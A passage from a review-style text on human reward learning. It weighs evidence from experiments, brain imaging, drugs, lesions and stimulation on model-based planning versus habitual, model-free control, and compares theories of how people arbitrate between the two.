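Another line of work still explains choices by reward, but without a single running estimate. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600,000 choices from 862 people. On each trial, participants picked one of four options and received 1 to 100 points, with payoffs that drifted over time. The researchers fitted models to some participants and used them to predict the choices of others.

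The best conventional model, which combined cached values with a tendency to repeat choices, predicted 60.6% of the choices, compared with 25% for guessing. Replacing its equations with small neural networks that could learn any rule for updating a value from the old value and the latest reward raised this only to 60.8%, so the particular equation wasn't the problem. Letting the values of the other options affect the update raised accuracy to 65.4%. A model with a richer memory of past rewards and choices reached 68.3%, the same as a general-purpose network with none of these restrictions.

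People's choices seem to depend on whether rewards are rising or falling, which a running average does not capture. Suppose someone has picked the same option twice and received 60 points the second time. The average is higher if the first reward was 80 than if it was 40, so a person relying on it should be more likely to pick the option again if the first reward was 80. People were more likely to do so if it was 40, as though they expected the improvement to continue. They also tended to pick one option many times in a row and then try all four in turn. The model with the richer memory reproduced these patterns. Some of its advantage may come from differences between people, however, because the researchers fitted one model to everyone and a flexible network can adapt its predictions to different kinds of people.

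In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) searched for explanations that people could read by having a language model repeatedly rewrite short computer programs that predict choices. They selected the programs first for accuracy and then for simplicity. On five datasets from humans, monkeys, rats and flies, most of the simplified programs predicted choices better than the best models that experts had written by hand.

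For people choosing among four options, the programs pointed to a rule in which the latest reward completely replaces the chosen option's value, as if the learning rate were 1, and the other options' values drift toward the average of recent rewards. Under this rule, a high reward on the last trial should make someone more likely to choose that option again. Earlier high rewards from the same option should make them more likely to switch, because those rewards no longer count toward that option's value but have raised the values of the others. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the data.

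In some of the programs, one different choice after a long run of the same choice could also wipe out the tendency to repeat it. In the data, longer runs made people less likely to return to an option they had left, once runs passed a certain length. A slowly growing habit like the café-goer's would barely weaken after one morning at home. Repetition in this task may reflect a decision to stick with an option for a while more than a habit that each choice strengthens.

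Kasenberg and colleagues caution that the programs are hypotheses and may not match what happens in the brain. The programs' agreement with the earlier study is not independent support, because both studies used the same kind of four-option task and Eckstein worked on both.

### The missing second step

In the picture task and the four-option task, each choice leads directly to its result, with no later steps to plan. These experiments can show that people don't keep a simple running average of rewards, but they provide little evidence about how people value an action whose reward comes several steps later.

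One of the datasets that Kasenberg and colleagues used involves two steps, but the subjects were rats. The programs usually included both model-based and model-free values, and the researchers could typically remove the model-free ones with little or no loss of accuracy. The red-screen results in people still need an explanation. Neither planning nor pure repetition would make someone more likely to repeat a first choice because of a good result unrelated to that choice. A cached value would, but so would a brief memory of choosing the left option and doing well. An experimenter could distinguish these two explanations by placing several other choices, or a demanding memory task, between the result and the next opportunity to choose, then checking whether the effect lasts.

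## Evidence from brain imaging, drugs and lesions

Choices alone rarely show whether planning and habit come from two brain systems or from one system working in different ways. Experiments on rats gave good reason to believe there are two, because damage to one brain area makes rats less habitual and damage to another makes them more habitual.

In these experiments, researchers destroy a small area on both sides of a rat's brain, then use outcome devaluation to test its lever pressing. A rat with damage to the dorsolateral striatum presses less for food it no longer wants even after long training, as an intact rat would after short training. A rat with damage to the dorsomedial striatum keeps pressing for unwanted food even after short training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, can have the same effect.

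Damage that only made rats clumsy or less hungry should not shift them toward habit in one case and away from it in another. The rats also still press the lever, so each kind of control can work without the other. In *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli review evidence that the two systems depend on at least partly different parts of the brain.

A lesion can show that an animal needs a brain area for some behaviour, but not what the area computes. A rat without a working dorsolateral striatum loses its habit, but that habit might have been a cached value, an action chain or a record of repetition. Lesion studies therefore support the distinction between goal-directed action and habit more directly than the distinction between model-based and model-free control.

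Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. Researchers fit a learning model to a person's choices, use it to calculate a quantity such as the reward prediction error on every trial, and look for brain areas where activity rises and falls with that quantity. A match shows that the two are correlated, but the person may not use the signal to choose, and another quantity that varies in a similar way may explain the activity equally well.

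### Surprise about what comes next

A planner has to learn which situation follows each action, and it can't learn this from reward prediction errors when there is no reward. In *States versus Rewards*, Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010) looked for a second learning signal, the *state prediction error*. It equals 1 minus the probability the person had assigned to the situation that followed.

Suppose a woman thinks that pressing the left key is equally likely to lead to either of two pictures. When the first picture appears, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, whether or not she is rewarded. With a learning rate of 0.2, she raises the probability of that picture to 0.6 and lowers the other to 0.4. If the second picture appears next time, the error is 0.6, and its probability rises to 0.52.

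The main analysis covered 18 people, who chose twice per trial between a left and a right key. The first choice led to one of two pictures with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the second led to one of three final pictures. For 80 trials, participants pressed the keys shown by the computer and earned nothing, so they could learn only the transitions. They were then told that the final pictures were worth 0, 10 and 25 cents, and chose freely for another 80 trials. This design is a human version of Tolman's latent learning experiments. On the first free choice, 13 of the 18 picked the better key, which a purely model-free learner could do only by luck.

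In the scanner, activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex and the intraparietal sulcus, a groove toward the back of the brain, rose with the state prediction error, even in the unpaid trials. Activity in the ventral striatum followed the reward prediction error and showed no sign of the state prediction error.

People with a stronger state error signal in the right intraparietal sulcus during the unpaid trials also made better choices at the start of the paid trials (r = 0.57). This makes it more likely that they were using what they had learned about the transitions, although 18 people is a small sample for a correlation.

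Surprising pictures also attract attention, which could produce a similar signal. Gläscher and colleagues reasoned that an unexpected reward, or the lack of an expected one, should attract at least as much attention. But the size of these reward surprises explained activity in the intraparietal sulcus less well than the state errors did. They accept that their experiment cannot completely rule out attention as the explanation.

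Planning quickly lost influence in this task. Its weight in the best-fitting model started at about 0.63 and halved roughly every eight trials. Unlike in the two-step task, the payoffs never changed, so cached values could soon become accurate.

### Looking ahead at the moment of choice

The state error concerns how people learn a map, so it does not show whether they search that map when they choose. Someone could make the same choices as a planner without looking ahead, by updating the value of every relevant action as soon as a reward arrives. A Dyna learner similarly computes its values in advance.

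A 2015 experiment with 20 people tested this using pictures that activate different parts of the brain. Each trial began with a choice between two faces or between two tools. One face and one tool always led to a pair of body parts, and the other face and tool always led to a pair of scenes. Participants then chose a picture from that pair for a chance of winning a dollar. As in the version with two pairs of spaceships, a planner can use a reward earned after choosing a face to make a better choice between the tools.

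The experimenters first located the brain areas in each person that responded most to body parts and to scenes. On a quarter of the trials, they showed grey boxes after the first choice instead of the next pictures, so activity in these areas could not come from seeing those pictures. People whose choices were more model-based had more activity in the area for the pictures their choice would have led to, compared with the area for the alternative (p = 0.036). The relationship remained when the analysis included only trials on which the person had reached the same kind of picture on the previous trial.

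Activity in the putamen, the outer part of the striatum, showed the opposite pattern. It followed model-free reward prediction errors. This signal was stronger in people who planned less, and it correlated negatively with signs of looking ahead (r = −0.73). Each first choice always led to the same place, so a planner should not be surprised on arriving there. A model-free learner can still have a prediction error there, because it stores separate values for the face and the tool that lead to the same pictures.

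These results support the idea that model-based choices involve thinking about what comes next. The scanner is too slow to show whether people searched through the possibilities step by step. Someone with a successor representation could bring the later pictures to mind without such a search, by looking up a stored prediction.

### The dispute over model-free signals

In the original two-step experiment, Daw and colleagues found a mixture of model-free and model-based prediction errors in the ventral striatum. In 2023, a group of critics argued that flawed analyses had probably produced such results. Using methods they considered more suitable, they found no model-free prediction errors there.

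A brain area that seems to track prediction error may only be responding to reward. Suppose a participant's expected chance of winning varies between 25% and 75%. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the prediction error lies between 0.25 and 0.75 after a win, and between −0.75 and −0.25 after a loss. Activity in an area that responded only to winning would therefore correlate quite well with the prediction error. To tell the two apart, researchers have to check whether the response to a win is smaller when the participant had a higher expectation of winning.

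The critics also found that instructions that led people to plan more correctly reduced their mental effort. This fits poorly with the usual view that model-free learning runs automatically and people plan only when the extra reward is worth the effort. The critics suggest that using one good model may take less effort than managing several strategies, and that model-free learning may not be automatic at all. But clear instructions also spare people the work of figuring out the task. The finding shows that planning becomes easier when people understand what they are doing, but it isn't a direct comparison between planning and looking up a cached value.

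Ding, Cockburn and colleagues (2026) scanned 179 people for *Model-based and model-free valuation signals in the human brain vary markedly*. They found model-free value signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, whether or not people's choices looked model-free. The strength of model-based value signals depended on how much people planned.

*Core Reinforcement Learning Computations Underlying Distinct Behavioral Strategies* (Ding, 2025), an earlier account of the study, describes the task. On each trial, participants made a single choice between two spaceships, each of which flew to its usual planet 70% of the time. The ship then landed at one of two mines, which yielded either a worthless rock or a gem worth up to 100 points. Ding used participants' choices and response times to sort them into 44 who mainly planned, 33 who looked model-free,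 40 who mixed the two and 62 who seemed to use neither.

For each method, Ding calculated how much more the chosen ship was worth than the rejected one. The model-free difference matched activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in all four groups, even among the 62 people who seemed to use neither method. A signal matching the model-based difference was clearly present only in the planners. Across people, the weight of model-free control in their choices was almost unrelated to the strength of the model-free signal (a correlation of −0.01), but those with a higher model-free weight tended to have a weaker model-based signal (−0.34).

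Ding takes this as evidence that the model-free system is always active. However, a signal that is about equally strong in everyone can't explain why some people's choices look more model-free than others'. The brain may calculate model-free values that the person doesn't use. A brief memory of the last result could also account for part of the signal, since the model-free value in this analysis included an adjustment for whether the last choice was rewarded.

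#### Can both results be right?

The two teams disagree less about the ventral striatum than they seem to. Ding found model-based prediction errors there but no significant model-free ones. The model-free errors appeared in the right caudate, in the upper striatum, in an analysis that controlled for reward size to meet the critics' objection. Both sets of results could be right if the earlier researchers looked for model-free errors in the wrong place.

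The caudate result is not very secure, though. It came from a small cluster that was statistically significant when Ding restricted the search to a region chosen in advance. The effect averaged over the whole caudate region fell short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.07). The result also fits poorly with the rat lesion studies. The caudate is the closest human equivalent of the dorsomedial striatum, which rats need for goal-directed action, while the putamen is closer to the dorsolateral striatum. In the 2015 experiment, the model-free errors appeared in the putamen.

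The way Ding modelled the task further complicates the comparison. The simulated model-free learner tracked how many points each gem was worth, while the planner recorded only whether there was a gem. This helped separate two signals that would otherwise be very similar, but some of the difference between them may reflect the size of a reward rather than how the person values an action.

The choices pose a similar problem, because for parts of Ding's task the chance of a gem depended on the ship and not on the planet it reached. Someone who understood this should repeat a winning choice even after a rare transition, which researchers normally read as model-free behavior. Ding points out that participants had received a detailed story and answered questions about it, yet 73 of the 179 fell into the model-free or mixed groups. This is evidence against the claim that people given good instructions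 rely only on planning, but weaker evidence than it would be in a task where the planet always determined the reward.

In the 2026 article, people who showed no model-based control in either their choices or their value signals also had impaired state prediction errors in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the intraparietal sulcus, much the same areas that Gläscher and colleagues had identified. Ding and colleagues suggest that these people may plan less because they have trouble learning an accurate map. The causation could also run the other way, because someone who has decided not to plan has little reason to notice where the ships land.

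### Raising dopamine

Researchers can test cause and effect more directly by changing brain chemistry. The brain converts L-DOPA, a common treatment for Parkinson's disease, into dopamine. If dopamine only carried model-free prediction errors, L-DOPA should mainly affect model-free learning.

Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan (2012), in *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*, found that L-DOPA affected planning instead. Eighteen healthy men did the two-step task twice, about a week apart, once after taking 150 milligrams of L-DOPA and once after a placebo. Neither the men nor the experimenters knew which had been given in each session. The weighting parameter w was higher with the drug in 14 of the 18 men (p = 0.005).

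A higher w alone could reflect weaker model-free control, but the drug also made choices depend more on the combination of reward and transition, which is a sign of planning. It did not detectably change the effect of reward alone or the learning rate, even when Wunderlich and colleagues allowed different learning rates for good and bad surprises. Stronger planning is therefore the more likely explanation, although a moderate change in model-free control could easily go undetected in an experiment with 18 people.

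The effect was strongest after trials without a reward. Dopamine may make it easier to switch to planning when something goes wrong, or it may improve working memory or reasoning, which planning requires. The drug reaches the whole brain, so the experiment can't show where it acted. It also can't show whether the drug changed how the men learned or how they used what they had learned.

*Dopamine enhances model-free credit assignment through boosting of retrospective model-based inference* (Deserno, Moran and colleagues, 2021) suggests that dopamine may help the two methods work together. The study linked dopamine to working out, after the event, which action deserves the credit for a reward. Suppose a man orders from two restaurants and finds one of the dishes delicious. He needs a model to work out later which restaurant made it, and he can then raise the cached value of ordering there.

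Wunderlich and colleagues had noted a similar possibility, that their results could also come from a model-free learner whose updates take the transitions into account. Both studies link dopamine to the use of a model, but they differ on whether dopamine strengthens planning at the expense of cached values or helps to train those values.

### Damage to the human prefrontal cortex

If the value signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex guide choice, damage there should change how people choose. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* compared 30 patients with damage in this area, 19 with damage elsewhere and 20 healthy people on the two-step task. Bleeding around the brain had caused the damage in most of the patients.

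Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex did not detectably change participants' tendency to repeat choices that had earned a reward. This is evidence against the idea that model-free values in that area drive the repetition, but it is not conclusive. The researchers assigned patients to the ventromedial group if any part of the area was damaged, so the remaining tissue may have been enough to support the tendency.

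The task could not test the model-based signals in the same way, because even the healthy group showed no clear planning that damage could disrupt. The participants were about 59 years old on average, and older people tend to plan less in this task. All three groups had still noticed the transitions, since they responded more slowly after a rare one.

The board game gave people more reason to plan. Players took turns with a computer opponent to place pieces on a four-by-nine board, each trying to get four in a row first. Ten patients with ventromedial damage played worse than both eight patients with damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people. Patients with more damage within the area tended to play worse, but the total amount of brain damage was not related to performance, so a general effect of brain injury is unlikely to explain the difference.

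A computer model of the players' moves suggested two reasons. The patients with ventromedial damage overlooked useful patterns on the board more often than either comparison group. They also looked fewer moves ahead than the other patients, though the difference from healthy people was not statistically significant. They were not clearly worse at judging the patterns they noticed. The damage therefore affected planning. But missing a row of three pieces may be a failure of attention, so the result doesn't show that the area calculates model-based values.

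The study also cites evidence that damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation, impairs planning in rodents and in people doing the two-step task. It raises the possibility that planning requires the hippocampus to imagine future situations and the prefrontal cortex to direct the search through them.

### Stimulating the brain while people break a habit

Magnetic stimulation can temporarily change activity in a healthy person's brain. In *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, Michiels, Man and colleagues (2026) used brain scans and magnetic stimulation in separate experiments to study how people override a practised response.

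Participants saw one of four cookies and had 0.6 seconds to press one of two keys, each of which fed it to a different alien. The better key earned gold or a diamond, worth 100 points, and the other earned a coin worth 5. Two of the cookies appeared about three and a half times as often as the others during training. On the third day, the experimenters announced that either gold or diamonds were now worth nothing. Participants then had to switch to the key that earned the coin for the cookies that had earned the now worthless reward.

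When people had to switch responses, their speed and accuracy fell further from training levels for the well-practised cookies than for the less-practised ones. Michiels and colleagues count this loss of the advantage gained from practice as an impairment caused by habit. Animal researchers usually apply a stricter standard, requiring performance to be worse than it would be after less training.

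The scans from 28 people partly matched the division found in rats. During training, the well-practised cookies produced more activity in areas for movement and touch and, in a separate search of the striatum, in the rear of the putamen. The less practised cookies produced more activity in the caudate and parts of the prefrontal cortex. People with more activity in the left rear putamen for well-practised cookies tended to slow down more when they had to switch (r = 0.48), but this correlation was not significant after correction for testing more than 25 areas.

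Switching away from a well-practised response was also associated with activity in the left premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. To test whether this area contributes to habits, Michiels and colleagues ran a second experiment with 26 people, 25 of whom they included in the analysis. Participants received magnetic pulses intended to reduce the area's activity in one session and sham stimulation in another, at least a week apart.

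Real stimulation made people more accurate in general, both during training and after the reward lost its value. If it had weakened habits, it should have helped mainly when people had to override a well-practised response. It had no significant effect on response times, and a separate finger-tapping test gave no sign that it had changed how well people could move.

Michiels and colleagues suggest that suppressing the habit system made people choose more deliberately. They compare their result with an experiment in rats that had formed a lever-pressing habit. Briefly silencing the infralimbic cortex, another part of the prefrontal cortex, after each press made the rats sensitive again to whether pressing produced the reward. That change specifically indicates goal-directed control. The improvement in people is less specific, because they also improved during training, when the practised response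 was still correct. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that the stimulation might have increased attention or motivation instead. The experiment is evidence that stimulating the premotor cortex can improve performance in this task, but not that it weakens habits.

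## When people plan and when they repeat

A person who can both plan and look up cached values needs some way to determine how much each method influences a choice, a process researchers call *arbitration*. The weighting parameter w describes the result of arbitration but doesn't explain why the same person plans in one task and hardly at all in the next. Four theories try to explain this, and each proposes that arbitration depends on a different quantity.

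### Trusting the more certain estimate

In their 2005 theory, Daw and colleagues proposed that each system tracks how uncertain it is about an action's value, and that the less uncertain system supplies the value. Uncertainty here means not knowing the true odds, which is different from risk. Someone who knows that a coin is fair can't predict the next toss but does know the odds.

Early in training, both systems' estimates are uncertain, but the planner's improve more from the same experience. Once the planner has learned that food follows a certain action, it can use that fact to value every earlier action, while the model-free system has to update its cached values one step back at a time. With long practice, both systems' estimates become more certain, and the error added by each step of the planner's search starts to matter, since looking up a cached value adds none.

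Suppose a driver is choosing the first of three turns, and each step she searches adds 1 unit of uncertainty. After a week, gaps in her map add 2 units, so planning has an uncertainty of 2 + 3 = 5. Her cached value has an uncertainty of 8, so she plans. After a year, planning has an uncertainty of 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 and the cached value has 2, so she follows habit. At the last turn she has only one step to search, so planning has an uncertainty of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. If the cached value there also had an uncertainty of 2, she would still plan.

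The simulations by Daw and colleagues showed the same pattern. After long training, caching controlled a simulated rat's lever press, but planning still controlled its next action, entering the food tray. Real rats seem to do this too, though in the main experiment cited, the effect was significant only when the analysis combined several groups of animals.

The evidence from people is mixed. In the task by Gläscher and colleagues, where payoffs never changed, planning lost most of its influence within a few dozen trials, as the theory predicts. But the theory was meant to explain why longer training makes behavior less sensitive to outcome devaluation, and longer training has rarely had that effect in people.

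### Thinking only when it is worth the delay

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, started from the fact that planning takes time. In their theory, the habit system stores a range of likely values for each action as well as an average. From these ranges, a person can estimate how much they would gain on average by learning an action's true value. Learning it helps only if it would change the choice, either because a seemingly worse action turns out to be best or because the favourite turns out to be worse than the runner-up. The person plans if this expected gain is greater than the cost of the delay:

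expected gain from better information > time needed to plan × average reward per unit of time

Suppose a man's usual café is worth 10 to him. A kiosk has an average value of 8, but its true value is equally likely to be 4 or 12. If he plans, he will find out which it is. He gains 2 if it is 12 and nothing if it is 4, so planning gains him 1 on average. If planning takes five seconds and he usually earns 0.1 units of reward per second, he gives up 0.5 units by planning, so he should plan. If he usually earns 0.3 per second, he gives up 1.5, so he should go to the café without planning. Once experience has narrowed the kiosk's value to between 7 and 9, planning can't change his choice, so it gains him nothing, however quick it is.

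This explains why habits would form with practice, but not when two actions are about equally good, since a little more information could still change the choice. It also fits an old observation that rats in mazes often pause at a junction and look back and forth between the paths, and do this less after long training.

The theory has trouble explaining how people respond to news. Hundreds of good trips have given the driver a very precise cached value for turning left, and a radio bulletin about a closed bridge doesn't make it less precise. The expected gain from planning therefore stays near zero, so the theory predicts that she will drive to the barrier. Some distracted drivers do, but most people who have just heard the news would take another route. Keramati and colleagues accept that verbal instructions can change the information available for planning without changing the expected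 gain that determines whether a person plans.

They also suggested that the background level of dopamine signals the average reward rate. More dopamine should then make people less willing to delay acting, so they should plan less. In the experiment by Wunderlich and colleagues, L-DOPA increased planning instead, which counts against this part of the theory unless the drug worked in some other way, such as by improving memory.

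### Following whichever system has predicted well lately

In *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*, Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) proposed that control depends on how reliable each system's predictions are. *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning*, which uses the same kind of model, calculates reliability from recent prediction errors. The model-based system's reliability depends on state prediction errors (errors in predicting which situation comes next), and the model-free system's depends on reward prediction errors. If a city keeps changing its one-way streets, a driver's map will often be wrong, and she should rely more on cached values. If the streets stay the same but the rewards keep changing, she should plan more.

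Recent errors are easy to track, but they reflect both a person's ignorance of the probabilities and the randomness of the outcomes. A person who knows that an action leads to one screen 70% of the time still has a state prediction error of 0.3 on common transitions and 0.7 on rare ones, for an average of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the probability were 90%, the average would be 0.18. A reliability measure based on the size of these errors would therefore rate the planner lower in the first case, even though the person's knowledge of the transitions is equally accurate in both. Under the theory of Daw and colleagues, randomness that the person already knows about should not lower the planner's reliability in this way.

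Brain scans give the reliability theory some support. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (Kim and colleagues, 2019) replicated an earlier finding that activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower side of the front of the brain, tracks the reliability of both systems. The activity most closely tracked the higher of the two reliabilities on each trial. The scans can't show that this area uses the signal to allocate control.

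### Weighing the reward against the effort

Kool and colleagues argue that people treat planning as costly in itself. On their account, the brain tracks how much reward each system earns in a given task and subtracts a mental cost from the planner's total. The cost covers the time planning takes and the lost chance to use limited attention for something else. Planning gains influence when

stakes × (reward from planning − reward from caching) > mental cost

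Suppose planning earns 6 points per trial, caching earns 5, and the effort of planning feels like losing 2 points. Planning isn't worthwhile, because it earns only 1 point more than caching. If every point becomes worth five times as much, that extra point is worth 5 of the original points, so planning is worth the effort. If both methods earn 5 points, raising the stakes makes no difference.

Estimating these costs and benefits could itself take effort. If people had to simulate planning to find out whether it was worthwhile, they would already have spent the effort. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2018), in *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, suggest that people may instead store a running estimate of how well each strategy has worked, or use simple cues to judge how hard a task looks. The decision to plan would then be partly model-free.

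| Theory | Quantity it tracks | When planning gains influence |
|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues | Uncertainty about an action's value | Early in training and close to the reward |
| Keramati and colleagues | Expected gain from better information, and the cost of delay | When options are close or poorly known and time is cheap |
| Lee and colleagues | Recent prediction errors of each system | When the map has predicted well and cached values have not |
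| Kool and colleagues | Extra reward from planning, and its mental cost | When planning earns more and stakes are high |

These quantities could all matter at once. A 2026 review, *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, treats uncertainty and mental demands as inputs to a single calculation of benefits and drawbacks.

People may also combine the two systems instead of choosing between them. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) had two groups complete about 400 trials of a three-step task. The results suggested that people plan a few steps ahead and use learned values for the rest, and that they plan fewer steps under time pressure. Dolan and Dayan describe another possibility, in which the planner trains the cached values, much as in Dyna, and so never has to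 take control. *Hierarchical Action Control* argues that nobody yet knows whether an arbitrator regulates the two systems.

### Giving people something else to remember

If planning uses limited mental resources, a second task that needs the same resources should reduce it. *The Curse of Planning* (Otto, Gershman and colleagues, 2013) tested this with the two-step task. On some trials, participants first saw two numbers that differed in value and in physical size. They had to remember both while making their choices and, after the outcome, indicate which side had shown the number larger in value or in size.

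On these trials people relied heavily on model-free control, and planning had almost no influence. The difference in planning between trials with and without the extra task was statistically significant (Daw, 2016, reports only p < 0.05). Kool and colleagues also cite an experiment in which magnetic pulses that disrupted the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area important for mental control, made choices more model-free.

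Both results suggest that planning needs resources that model-free choice doesn't need. They don't show that anyone weighed the effort of planning against its benefits, because a person whose memory is full may be unable to plan.

In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) trained people on the two-step task for three days. One group of 22 had the extra memory task every day, and another group of 23 had it only on the third. After training, the memory task no longer impaired planning. Planning may therefore take less mental effort as people get to know a task, though the participants may instead have learned the simple rules that Akam and colleagues warned about.

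### Raising the stakes

The cost-benefit account predicts that higher stakes will increase planning, but only in a task where planning earns more. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) tested this with two tasks in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*. Ninety-eight people did a version with two pairs of spaceships and changing payoffs, in which planning increased earnings. Another 100 did the original two-step task, in which planning hardly increases earnings. On some trials, rewards were worth five times as much as on others.

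In the spaceship task, the median w was 0.65 when stakes were low and 0.87 when they were high, a reliable but fairly small effect (d = 0.32). In the original task, stakes had almost no effect on w (d = 0.05). Participants' choices in that task still became less random when more money was available (d = 0.40 in both tasks), so they had noticed the stakes.

This result fits the cost-benefit account better than it fits a general effect of motivation. But unlike the other task, the original has chance transitions and a second choice, which may make planning too difficult for extra effort to help much. The same researchers made a closer comparison in their 2018 experiments on decision trees.

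### Adding a step to the plan

In the first of those experiments, 98 people tried to reach whichever of three planets currently gave the largest reward. On easy trials, they chose among three spaceships that each always flew to a different planet. On hard trials, they first chose between two space stations, each leading to a particular pair of ships, and then chose a ship. The rewards were the same, but the first choice on hard trials required looking one step further ahead.

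The average w was 0.70 on easy trials and 0.50 for the first choice on hard trials (d = 0.45). It rose to 0.71 for the second choice on hard trials, when only one step remained. People also earned less on hard trials, so planning less reduced their earnings.

They might have planned less because they couldn't remember where the stations led. The second experiment therefore gave 102 people ten seconds for each choice instead of two, and they had to reach the right planet 15 times in a row before starting. Sometimes the screen showed a diamond on one planet worth 200 points, compared with a usual maximum of 9, and only the correct route led to it. The 54 people who chose correctly on every diamond trial clearly knew the routes, but they still planned less on ordinary hard trials than on easy ones (d = 0.28).

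Kool and colleagues conclude that people were partly unwilling to plan, not just unable to. The diamond trials don't settle this completely, because participants in those trials already know which planet to aim for. On an ordinary trial, they have to recall how much reward each planet has been giving and also work out the route. The theory of Daw and colleagues also predicts less planning on hard trials, because each extra step of search adds error, and it does so without assuming that people avoid mental effort.

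Two more experiments used coin-or-nothing payoffs, as in the original two-step task, so planning earned no more than caching. One closely matched the second experiment apart from the payoffs, and its w was lower by 0.21 on easy trials and by 0.18 for the first choice on hard ones. This supports the idea that people plan less when planning earns them nothing extra, and the comparison avoids the large differences between tasks in the experiment on stakes. But coin-or-nothing payoffs also give less information about which planet is best, which may have affected the estimates.

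The account also predicts that people will stop planning when it takes effort and brings no extra reward, but their average w in the same two experiments was still between 0.55 and 0.59. They may have kept a habit of planning from daily life, where it is usually worth the effort, or needed more than 200 trials to learn that it didn't help. Either explanation would mean that people adjust their planning to a task only roughly.

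Kim and colleagues found that people planned more as a task became more complex, except when it was also more uncertain where their actions would lead. A harder task can make planning more demanding, but it can also make cached values less useful, and a theory has to account for both effects.

### Learning that planning pays

Held and colleagues asked whether people learn the value of planning from experience. They gave 140 students the task with two pairs of spaceships. In the first 125 trials, the pair changed 80% of the time for 71 students and stayed the same 80% of the time for the other 69. Planning helps more when the pair keeps changing, because repeating a successful choice works nearly as well when the pair stays the same. Nobody told the students about this difference.

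In the next 125 trials, the pair changed half the time for everyone. The students who had trained with frequent changes had an average w of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the others (d = 0.4). Both groups faced the same conditions by then, so the first group must have carried something over from training.

These students may have learned that planning was worth the effort, as Held and colleagues propose. Or they may simply have become better at applying what they learned with one pair to the other, since they had more practice at it. The evidence also depends on the fitted model. A direct analysis of how often students returned to a planet after good and bad results found no significant difference between the groups.

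### Does stress make people fall back on habit?

Stress should be a good test of arbitration because researchers believe it impairs the prefrontal cortex, which planning depends on. Early experiments seemed to confirm this. After a stressful procedure, people in devaluation tests kept responding for food they no longer wanted, whether the stress came before training or after the food had lost its value. In *Working memory capacity protects model based learning from stress*, Otto, Raio and colleagues (2013) paired a stressor with the two-step task and measured cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress. Larger rises in cortisol went with less planning, but only in people with low working memory capacity.

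Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, found no shift from goal-directed to habitual control after stress among 129 people. Participants first learned which key would turn the screen blue or orange for each of ten pictures. Half then went through a stressful procedure, either a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of a jury or arithmetic on camera with a foot in ice water. The rest did a harmless version. Everyone then practised one key for each of eight pictures, 98 times per picture, to earn money or avoid losing it.

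In the final test, participants no longer earned money and had to produce a given colour again. They were slower and made more errors when this required the key they had not practised, which showed that the practised responses interfered. This interference was no greater in the stressed group. For both errors and response times, the data were about five times more likely if stress had no effect on the interference than if it had one. Cortisol had risen sharply after the stressful procedures, and the result was the same when the analysis included only the stressed people whose cortisol had clearly risen.

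The habits in this experiment were fairly weak. When people could press either key, they chose the right-hand key 70% of the time if they had practised it and 64% of the time if they had practised the left-hand one. The test also measured interference from practised responses rather than model-based choice, and Zwosta and colleagues did not measure working memory. Their result therefore doesn't directly contradict the finding by Otto, Raio and colleagues.

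The older evidence has weakened in other ways, however. In the early devaluation experiments, stressed people differed from unstressed people only in the first few trials of the test. A later study with a stronger devaluation method found no effect of stress. Two exact replications found none either, although they are hard to interpret because even the unstressed participants failed to adjust to the devaluation. The remaining positive results depend on conditions that vary between studies, such as a strong cortisol response, chronic stress, poor working memory or a missed reward on the previous trial. Some of these effects may be real, but chance findings in subgroups would also produce a scattered pattern like this. Brief stress probably does not generally push people toward habit.

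### Do planners work harder?

The cost-benefit account assumes that planning takes more effort than using cached values. This assumption seems to contradict the 2023 finding that clearer instructions made people plan more correctly with less mental effort.

A defender of the account can answer that instructions reduce the effort of planning. Someone who clearly understands how the task is laid out has less to work out on each trial, so under this account they should plan more and find it easier. The decision-tree experiments fit this answer. More thorough training on the routes and more time to choose raised w by almost 0.2, both on easy trials and for the first choice on hard ones.

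This answer preserves the account but makes it harder to test. If the effort of planning can fall whenever people plan more, almost any result will fit. Researchers therefore need to measure that effort separately from the choices it is supposed to explain, possibly through response times. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues, 2025) models effort as arising when a person overrides a habit or chooses between options of similar value. In data from 23 people who had received the magic carpet story, the model predicted how long people took over the second choice but not the first, which is the one that requires planning. The paper attributes this failure to the design of the task and suggests changes.

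A more direct method would be to let well-instructed people choose between trials that require planning and trials that pay the same without it. In other experiments, people who can pick between two tasks tend to avoid the one that needs more mental control, though a higher reward can offset this. If people had no preference between the two kinds of trial, the effort of planning would be a poor explanation for any model-free choices they still made.

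## What happens when the two systems disagree

Memory load, low stakes and time pressure can all make a person rely less on planning, and *Spontaneous mind wandering impairs model-based decision making* reports that drifting attention can too. These shifts matter mainly when planning and cached values favour different actions. A person may then choose one action in the morning and the other at night, even though she has learned nothing new and wants the same things.

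### One set of facts, two choices

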